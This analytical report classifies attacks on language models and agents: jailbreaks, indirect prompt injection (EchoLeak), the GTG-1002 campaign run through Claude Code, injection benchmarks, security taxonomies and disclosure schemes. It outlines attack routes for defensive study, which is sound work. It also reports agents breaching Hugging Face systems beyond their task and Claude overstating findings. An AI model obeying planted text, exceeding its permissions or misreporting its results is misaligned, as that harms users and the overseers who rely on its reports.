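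The best candidate for the boundary is the safety behaviour of the whole service, rather than any single safeguard. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the guardrails as a restriction that users had got past within days of release. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's early claim because, it said, he had not bypassed the safety classifiers. Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because it based the release on several layers of protection, and an attacker who gets past one of them may still be unable to do harm. But a harmful answer that the classifiers never flag is still a failure of the service. Someone who defeats the service's safety behaviour has exploited a vulnerability but has not necessarily intruded, because that boundary limits what the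 service will produce rather than who may reach something, as an authorisation boundary does.

### Sorting attacks by route and effect

With premises 2 and 3 corrected, the argument supports classifying an attack by its route and its effect separately. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, already sorted intrusions by both technique and result. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, characterises jailbreaks in more detail, by the attacker's access, the timing, how the attacker manipulates the prompt, and whether the attack extends to tools or other parts of a system.

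Security researchers have found contextual attacks that do more than produce a harmful answer. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, found by the security firm Varonis, that let attackers extract a user's data with a specially written link. Microsoft fixed it in August 2026. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates an attack that got an AI agent to leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. Tenable sells security products, so it had a reason to choose a striking example, but the example does show that text can trigger a harmful action.

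| Effect | Through context | Through intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | A user persuades a chatbot to write an exploit | A thief steals the weights, retrains the copy and gets it to write an exploit |
| Data loss | A link makes Copilot disclose a user's data, as in the case the OECD describes | Someone with a stolen password reads another customer's conversations |
| Unauthorised action | A prompt gets an agent to book a free trip, as in Tenable's demonstration | An intruder enters the booking system and sets the price to zero |
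| Lasting change | A button plants a note in an assistant's memory, as Microsoft found | An intruder replaces the model that the public uses |

The attacks in the middle column work through what a model reads, even if they end up crossing a boundary, while those in the right-hand column begin with the attacker crossing a boundary by other means.

A single list of categories has to leave out one of these dimensions or mix them together. A list organised by route would group the free trip with the chatbot's exploit, although a fixed check on the price would stop the free trip and no similar check exists for the exploit. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same jailbreak technique poses a categorically different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's live systems. A list organised by effect would group the Copilot link with the stolen password, although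 changing the password would stop only the attack that used it.

Mixed lists, with entries such as "jailbreak", "data theft" and "fraud", also have overlapping categories. Tenable's demonstration could go under at least two of these, so two organisations might file it differently and be unable to compare their totals. Howard and Longstaff found the same problem in the lists of their time. A virus could contain a logic bomb (code that waits for a trigger), and real attackers combined several methods. They considered two-dimensional schemes better, but still flawed.

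The grid has faults too. Thacker describes how a malicious e-mail can extract a user's data by making the assistant display an image from the attacker's server, send the attacker an e-mail, or visit a web address that contains the data. All three methods belong in the same cell, but each needs a different fix. An attack can also belong in more than one cell. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the flaw Varonis found in Copilot involved both leaking data and planting lasting instructions in the assistant's memory. Anyone classifying that attack would have to record each step separately.

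## When the model has tools: how an attack through text can lead to intrusion

A model that can only write replies does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote. A model with tools can read files, send messages and run code, so a person who changes its behaviour may get it to do those things without having a password. Developers call such a model an agent when it works through several steps towards a goal. Contextual attacks are hardest to distinguish from intrusion when they target agents, because a few sentences in an e-mail can let a stranger read a company's documents.

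### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. It also wrote debugging notes to any file the customer named. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

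The compiler was a deputy, a program that uses legitimate authority on other people's behalf. Hardy calls it confused because its authority came from two sources, the customer and its own permission to write in the directory, and it could not indicate which one it was using. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy's solution was to attach permission to each request. The customer would hand the compiler a token, called a capability, that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

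An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with its user's permissions while reading text written by people who don't have them. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Tool descriptions and results enter the same context as the agent's instructions and are written in the same ordinary language, so a connected tool can work against the user through the text it returns.

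### The user who persuades and the stranger who plants

The text that misleads an agent can come from its user or from a third party. NIST uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection, in which the text comes from a third party. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats all agent hijacking as injection, in which the model mistakes text with little authority for text with more. It treats jailbreaking a chatbot as a broader category, because a user can persuade a model without pretending to be someone with more authority.

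Comparing each attacker's permissions with the model's helps show whether that attacker can cross a boundary. Suppose a bank's assistant opens records using each customer's own login. A customer who manipulates it gets only what she could have opened herself. If the assistant instead uses a login that opens every account, she might get a stranger's balance. The customer in Hardy's story was also using a program with more access than their own, so a confused deputy doesn't require a third party.

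A third-party attacker usually has far fewer permissions than the assistant. Someone who sends an e-mail to a company has no right to read its files, but the assistant that processes the e-mail may be able to read thousands of them.

### Whether a model can keep instructions apart from data

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers can't repair a language model the way Tymshare could have repaired its compiler. A language model only predicts the next fragment from all the text so far, and nothing in the mechanism marks the developer's instruction as a command or a stranger's e-mail as data. Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions, or label some text as data, but he regards this as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

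He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after its developers have limited what the system can do.

Later work mostly supports him. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared mathematical space without an enforced separation. This leaves open a future design that does enforce one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that such a design might include, for example, blocks of text that the model can't treat as commands. The design would have to let the model learn from an untrusted document without the document changing the model's goals or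 permissions.

A separation that works most of the time is weaker than it sounds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an attacker can use an automated search to find the cases where it fails. In ordinary reliability engineering, by contrast, nobody is looking for the rare input that causes a failure.

*Agent Security Is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that separating instructions from data would prevent many injections, but doubts that it would be enough, because false data can steer an agent that follows no outside instructions. For example, an agent that pays invoices might pay a forged one with the attacker's account number even if it separated instructions from data perfectly, because the invoice contains no instructions. Human clerks pay forged invoices too. Part of the risk comes from letting anyone make payments without an independent check,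 and a better model wouldn't remove that part.

### How often planted instructions work

Injections now succeed much less often against the best models, which is compatible with David C's argument. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from one benchmark in July 2026. Against Claude Opus 4.8, attackers had a 0.5% chance of succeeding on one attempt and 5.5% within 15. Against Opus 5, the chances were 0.2% and 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, at 20.0% within 15 attempts, even though FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for it. Resistance to malicious users evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to planted instructions.

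Gray Swan's tracker has more recent figures from December 2026. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, the two best results. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, so a company that runs either on its own machines has to supply any external safeguards itself.

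Gray Swan pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. Its figures are easier to compare than the developers' own. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 for injection in four settings, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, using known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.x.

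Repeated attempts help an attacker, though less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan result in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The last figure would be about 99% if the attempts were independent. The difference suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and was weak against others. An attacker who finds a weak point can use it repeatedly, and sending the same e-mail to every employee of a company takes almost no effort.

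Users may not notice when an attack works. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

As with jailbreaks, attackers who adapt can do much better than fixed tests suggest. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites 2025 studies in which people and adaptive programs had success rates near 100% against models that had scored almost perfectly on benchmarks, though those models are now old.

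### EchoLeak: an e-mail that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mail and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract some of that material by sending an e-mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the threat model. The attacker has no login and can't query Copilot. The victim is an employee who uses Copilot normally and doesn't have to click anything in the e-mail.

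| Step | Access in use | Authorisation boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions | What any correspondent has | None |
| Copilot retrieves the e-mail while answering a question | The employee's permission to read her own mail | None |
| Copilot puts sensitive material into its reply, following the instructions | The employee's permission to read internal files | None, because the reply goes to the employee |
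| The employee's application sends that material outside while displaying the reply | The application's permission to load web content | The boundary around the organisation's data |

The second and third steps are an indirect prompt injection, and the fourth makes the whole attack an intrusion, because an outsider obtains data the organisation had closed to him. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), likewise describes an "unauthorized attacker" who can disclose information over a network. Yet the attacker never bypasses a login. As in Hardy's story, every program has permission for what it does, and checking each one separately would reveal no violation.

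The attack had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter on links in Copilot's replies, and its restrictions on where the application could load content from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a working product, though "demonstrated" would be more accurate, since it was done by researchers reporting a flaw.

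Permissions limited the damage because Copilot could disclose only what that employee was entitled to read. An attack on a junior employee would therefore normally yield less than one on a finance director. Copilot couldn't send e-mail by itself, but displaying a reply could still leak data. A developer who lists only an agent's named tools will miss other ways for data to leave, such as this one.

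### GTG-1002: a false role, then break-ins elsewhere

In the second case, the model's own users persuaded it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

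The group already had access to Claude through accounts that Anthropic later banned. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This contextual reasoning attack defeated Claude's safety behaviour, but Anthropic reports no break-in to its own systems, so this step crossed no authorisation boundary there.

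Claude then examined the targets' networks from outside. Looking at the parts of a network that are visible to the whole internet doesn't normally cross a boundary either. A human operator reviewed the results and approved the move to exploitation. Where exploitation succeeded, the group had intruded into the target's systems. Stolen credentials then gave access to more systems inside the network, and using them crossed more boundaries. Operators approved the use of these credentials and, at the end, decided which data to take.

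Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. These are the company's own judgments, and it could observe only the part of the operation that used Claude.

In EchoLeak, Copilot had permissions that the attacker lacked. Claude, by contrast, had no special right to enter any target's network, and the group supplied the connections to its tools. The group gained labour and skill by deceiving Claude. Claude was therefore not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, even though the group had misled it about whom it was working for.

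Anthropic and the targets could therefore have stopped the operation at different points. Anthropic could refuse the requests, detect the pattern or close the accounts. It eventually detected the activity because the attack was sustained, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them. The targets had no control over Claude's refusals, but their passwords, software updates and internal barriers could still block the later steps, just as they could against a human team.

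### Chains of steps, and limits on tools

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber-security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an intrusion without a contextual attack, because no outsider had persuaded the agents to do it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) attributes the breach to extreme pursuit of an assigned goal combined with incomplete isolation.

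Attackers can also break in first and use text afterwards. Matsuoka describes how, in July 2025, someone used a source-control token with excessive permissions to put destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The instructions were meant to change an agent's behaviour on users' machines, but they failed because of a syntax error. A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a software package, and the malicious code tried to get AI coding agents already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. The agents may have been confused deputies, but the malicious code was already running on the machine when it instructed them.

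A threat model for an agent should describe an attack as a sequence of steps, because a single label such as "prompt injection" or "data breach" would hide the order of events in all these cases. For each step, it should record who is acting, what access they have, whether they cross an authorisation boundary and whose boundary it is. EchoLeak would then appear as an injection that led to data loss, GTG-1002 as a jailbreak that led to intrusions elsewhere, and the Amazon Q case as an intrusion that led to an attempted injection.

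Separating the steps also shows what each defence can do. For one attempt at an indirect prompt injection, the chance of harm is roughly:

P(harm) = P(the text reaches the model) × P(the model follows it, once it arrives) × P(the tools allow the action, once the model tries it)

Training and classifiers reduce the second factor, but David C argues that they can't be relied on to make it zero, and an attacker can keep trying. A fixed permission can make the third factor zero for a particular action. If an agent can read a database but has no permission to delete from it, any deletion it attempts after a successful injection will fail, however many tries the injection took. David C suggests logging failed tool calls too, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and the failures may reveal them early.

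Refusal therefore affects how often an agent attempts something harmful, while permissions limit what an attempt can achieve. David C puts that limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. To keep it low, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends labelling untrusted data with its origin and having software outside the model check each tool call against a policy. That software can also have flaws, but programmers can test a fixed rule more thoroughly than a model's trained tendency to refuse.

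Researchers have paid little attention to harmful actions by agents, such as misusing tools or escaping a restricted environment. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 66% concerned inputs to agents, such as injections and jailbreaks, and only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with agents' actions.

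Permissions protect less when attackers supply their own tools, as the group GTG-1002 did. Anthropic could restrict what its service offered, but it didn't control the systems the group had connected Claude to, so the remaining limits were on the targets' networks.

Tight permissions also make agents less useful. David C mentions a rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could not have searched internal files while reading a stranger's e-mail, and EchoLeak would have failed. But an employee also couldn't ask it to compare a supplier's e-mailed offer with last year's contract. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes included an option to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which leaves each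 customer to decide how much usefulness to give up.

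## How security taxonomies and reporting schemes sort these attacks

Security teams keep shared catalogues of attacks so that organisations can count the same things and learn from one another's cases. These catalogues all include attacks that consist only of text, but they classify them differently. A catalogue can sort attacks by route, effect or the asset harmed. Some sort by the mistake that made the attack possible, so one category can include attacks that differ in route, effect and asset.

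The simplest kind of jailbreak is a good test case for these schemes. Suppose a user with her own account persuades a general-purpose chatbot to write instructions for making a chemical weapon. The chatbot has no tools, nobody has planted text for it to read, and the user sees no one else's data.

### NIST: the goal, then the capability

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models first by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service, make it perform wrongly, extract private information or enable misuse. Under each goal they list the capabilities an attacker needs. One technique can therefore appear under several goals, and their index lists prompt injection under all four.

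In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the system's main user and attacks it by sending queries. The attacker may want forbidden output, private information from the model's context, or control over an agent's tools. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on output. "Direct prompt injection" is a narrower term, because it requires the user's instructions to come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. By these definitions, a user can jailbreak a model without injecting anything if the context contains no instructions more trusted than the user's. The taxonomy isn't quite consistent about this, since its index labels all direct prompting attacks "prompt injection".

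Misuse enablement also includes "fine-tuning circumvention", in which an attacker alters a model's parameters to remove its refusals. This requires control of the model, while a jailbreak requires only queries. An attacker who retrains stolen weights and one who jailbreaks a chatbot therefore have the same goal but need different capabilities. Classifying attacks by both goal and capability is close to recording their effect and route separately.

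An attacker can control a model without breaking into a system. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services and openly available weights as ways to get control, so a paying customer, a student with a downloaded model and a thief could all have the same capability. Only the thief broke in, and an ordinary break-in is outside their taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. A security team that used only this taxonomy could record what an attacker controlled but not whether the attacker was allowed to control it.

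The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. Its publication page lists a corrected version from April 2025 and an error noted in June, but no 2026 edition.

### MITRE: one entry for the talker and the thief

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit that maintains several widely used security lists. It describes an attack as a series of steps, each with a tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and a technique (how they do it). The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, including "Initial Access", "Privilege Escalation" and "Exfiltration" (getting stolen data out).

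MITRE's technique AML.T0054, "LLM Jailbreak", covers any way of getting a model to override its safety behaviour and produce what it should withhold. It includes persuasive prompts and meaningless strings, as well as retraining a model, editing its weights and removing its guardrails. MITRE notes that changing the weights is possible with open models or when the attacker has gained full access to the target. Because the entry is defined by effect, it groups attackers who only send prompts with intruders who alter the model itself.

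The grouping helps an analyst anticipate what an attacker might do next. MITRE lists several possibilities, such as writing malicious commands, calling an agent's tools or using the agent as a hidden channel for controlling other machines. The grouping is less helpful to a developer choosing a defence, because a classifier on the public service has no effect on a retrained copy stored on a thief's computer.

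An analyst can still tell the two attacks apart by reading the whole series of steps. The thief's record would show how he got into the provider's systems and took the weights before he retrained them, while the talker's would show only that she used the service and jailbroke it. The tactic for the talker's first step, "AI Model Access", does not show whether an attacker had permission, because MITRE uses it for a public API, a product built on a model and access to the system that houses the model. The analyst has to get that from the description of the case.

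MITRE changed the jailbreak entry in May 2026. An earlier wording, preserved in a third-party copy, insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, divided jailbreaks into black-box and white-box according to the access they required. The current text keeps those labels only for automated searches and gives more space to strategies such as role-play, fiction and gradual escalation. MITRE also raised the entry's maturity label from "Demonstrated", for techniques shown in research or controlled settings, to "Realized". Indirect prompt injection is still only "Demonstrated", which fits EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found and reported.

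Many ATLAS entries link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusion. The entries for phishing and for exploiting a public-facing application (which would cover SQL injection) have such links, but those for jailbreaks and prompt injection do not. This is only weak evidence that MITRE sees no equivalent for them in ordinary hacking, because the entry for a reverse shell, a standard hacking tool, has no link either.

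### OWASP: a list of priorities

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose lists of common risks are a standard starting point for software developers. It published the third version of its list for language-model applications on 4 August 2026 and again ranked prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

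SC Media lists the other nine entries in order, with disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The rest are risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, runaway use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that models use to look up documents, and careless handling of a model's output. The categories are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a route, disclosure is an effect, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, is a design fault. EchoLeak could go under at least two of them. This overlap would be a serious defect in a scheme for counting attacks, but OWASP's list is meant to help developers decide what to work on first, and they can usefully work on both the route and the effect.

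Practitioners' votes largely determine OWASP's ranking. Invicti (2026) reports that for the 2026 version OWASP also analysed a collection of real incidents for the first time, and that the two sources disagreed in places. Prompt injection kept first place even though it accounts for relatively few recorded incidents. The incident count is probably too low, because victims often don't notice a successful injection and many jailbreaks wouldn't be recorded anywhere, though practitioners may also be overrating the risk.

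OWASP appears to classify jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. A note on a site run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, quotes OWASP as calling jailbreaking the special case in which a model "disregards its safety protocols entirely". The 2026 version further widened the prompt injection entry to cover attacks through images and other media, text that persists in a model's memory, and the damage an agent can do. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project leads as telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead make the surrounding system safe. That advice helps little with the chatbot in the test case, which has no tools to restrict.

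### CWE and CVE: the mistake and the product

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Its entry for prompt injection is *CWE-1427*, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE allows people to cite this entry as the cause of real vulnerabilities. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry to November 2024 and its latest change to April 2026, and still lists it as "Incomplete".

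MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as a product building prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's directives. This definition sorts by cause, placing the fault in the application that assembles the prompt and assigning responsibility to whoever wrote that application. Under this definition, if a shop's AI assistant obeys a line hidden in a product review, the shop's programmers made the mistake, even though another company trained the model.

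The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each individual flaw in a product its own number. In August 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 numbered flaws that cite CWE-1427. The newest was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where an injection could bypass the consent step before an agent runs a command. Another, which GCVE published in 2025, let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue on the programming platform GitLab. A flaw in the code editor Eclipse Theia, which GCVE published in June 2026, let files in a malicious project override the system prompts of the editor's AI agent.

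All three records name a product with numbered versions and something the attacker should not have been able to reach or change. The case of the chatbot that wrote weapon instructions has neither. The missing version number may not matter, since EchoLeak received a CVE number even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. It probably matters more that the chatbot's attacker did not reach or change anything off limits. Three records out of 19 are a small sample, but they suggest that a team counting AI vulnerabilities from this list would find injections that led to intrusion and few, if any, ordinary jailbreaks.

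### What companies do with a report

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of ordinary security flaws, or at least have a channel for receiving such reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who find jailbreaks have no dependable equivalent. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

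Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) say they exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. These programmes accept conventional problems, such as flaws that let someone take company data or enter another user's account. Microsoft similarly leaves harmful content unrated in its severity ratings for AI.

Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark a reply as unsafe or fill in a form about unlawful content, but neither option has room to explain the method behind a jailbreak. Google also says on the form that it may take no action. They dispute Google's reason too, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic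 quickly added to Fable 5 partly supports their argument. Google could reply that making a model hard to jailbreak takes longer than blocking one technique. Even if that is right, a company would still need a report of the technique to block it quickly.

SpaceXAI tells people to report problems with its models by e-mail. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and a company can act on a report without answering it, but the sender cannot tell whether it has.

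OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

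Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it would give it to attackers. They object to agreements with no end date, since the older custom in computer security was an embargo of a few months, during which a researcher could still privately warn other affected companies. These warnings matter a great deal for jailbreaks, because a technique that works on one developer's model may work on a competitor's, and the current agreements don't clearly allow the finder to tell the competitor.

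Anthropic has since opened a second channel, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on different terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other developers. Anthropic therefore treats people who find cyber jailbreaks almost like people who find software flaws, but treats those who find chemical-weapons jailbreaks like contractors bound to confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government after it restricted Fable 5. Another explanation, more favourable to Anthropic, is that defenders can use details of a cyber technique to protect their systems, whereas few people outside the company could do anything useful with a method for extracting weapon instructions. This would justify keeping the prompts secret, but not keeping other developers uninformed.

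They also suspect that developers ignore some reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence. The evidence is indirect and does not show that any company left a report unanswered for this reason. Legal scholars warned of the incentive in 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability, then withdrew its support.

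Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by a published standard, notify every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited embargo. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to the center. The comparison with software is imperfect because a reworded jailbreak may get past the fix, so even late publication could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential and let researchers describe their work only in general terms.

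### The two lists in frontier safety frameworks

The largest developers have also published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, which group attacks by the asset at risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and all but the one from Naver, a South Korean company, include security for the weights.

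METR defines weight security as measures to stop unauthorised people from getting access to a model's weights, and deployment mitigations as measures to stop unauthorised use of the model's dangerous capabilities. Developers have built this distinction into their plans, and it matches the one between an intruder and a customer who breaks the terms of service.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, sets separate requirements for safeguards and security. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability must have "robust and effective safeguards" before OpenAI deploys it, and "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is developing it. The different timing makes sense because a thief can steal weights as soon as they exist, while customers can jailbreak a model only once they have access to it. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during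 development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The two lists also tend to be written with different attackers in mind. METR describes weight security as protection against increasingly sophisticated adversaries. On the misuse side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviewed its members' frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It found that the thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern help for people with little skill, and generally don't address what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with a model. A framework based on the assumption that skilled attackers steal the weights and unskilled ones write prompts would not account for GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group that used ordinary accounts and a false story.

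### One jailbreak in every scheme

The table shows where the test case, in which a user talks a chatbot into giving chemical-weapon instructions, would go in each scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the jailbreak goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues | Goal, then capability | Misuse enablement, through queries |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | Aim and method of each step | "LLM Jailbreak", and arguably direct prompt injection too |
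| OWASP's 2026 list | A mixture of routes, effects and design faults | Prompt injection |
| CWE-1427, by MITRE | Mistake in the product | Doubtful |
| CVE | Individual flaw in a product | Probably nowhere |
| Microsoft's severity ratings | Harm to users and their data | Harmful content, with no severity rating |
| Vulnerability programmes of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Type of flaw | Out of scope |
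| Weapons bounties of OpenAI and Anthropic | Subject of the harmful output | In scope, for researchers the company has accepted |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Asset to protect | Safeguards on use, not security of the weights |

MITRE ATLAS has overlapping definitions of direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. Both entries include users who misuse a model to generate harmful content, so two analysts could correctly file the same conversation under different numbers.

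Whether CWE-1427 applies depends on how the developer imposed the ban that the user got around. The entry covers cases where a model can't distinguish the user's words from the developer's directives. It arguably fits if the developer banned weapon instructions in the system prompt and the user got the model to disregard the ban. If the developer instead trained the ban into the weights, the entry doesn't fit, because the prompt contained no directive that the model could confuse with the user's words. The user can't see which method the developer chose, and the weapon instructions are equally dangerous either way.

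Google DeepMind's safety framework includes measures against misuse of its models for chemical weapons, yet Google's vulnerability programme doesn't accept reports that those measures have failed. A company could defend this by saying that the engineers who repair login systems don't retrain models. That would justify sending the report to another team, but an in-product feedback button is a poor substitute for that team.

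Changing one fact in the test case would remove most of the disagreement. Suppose the user had persuaded the chatbot to print another customer's messages, again using only text and her own account. Vassilev and colleagues would call this a privacy compromise, and the flaw could receive a CVE number, as GitLab's did. Microsoft might rate it critical, and the companies that turn away jailbreaks would have reason to accept the report. The weapons bounties would be the wrong place to send it. The route is the same in both cases, so the people who run these schemes must be responding to whether the attacker reached somebody else's data.

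## How serious an attack without intrusion can be

Companies usually start from a severity score when deciding how quickly to fix a security flaw. Common scores measure damage to computer systems, which suits intrusion well, but a jailbreak can help someone build a weapon without damaging any system. Resilient Cyber argues that when a security problem cannot be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so that they know what to deal with first. It adds that the security industry took two decades to learn this about software flaws. The AI industry had no such standard in June 2026, when the US government restricted a flagship model over a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor.

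### Scoring a jailbreak like a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual severity scale for software. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, which combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Take the user who persuades a chatbot, through her own account, to write instructions for a chemical weapon. Four metrics describe how easy her attack is, and each has a fixed numerical value. She attacks over a network (0.85), the attack needs no special conditions (0.77), she needs no privileges on the system (0.85), and no other user has to do anything (0.85). CVSS multiplies these values together with a constant:

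exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

This is the highest exploitability a flaw can have. For the damage, the scorer enters 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high loss of each security property:

loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

impact = 6.42 × loss

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero, however easy the attack is. Otherwise the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth and capped at 10.

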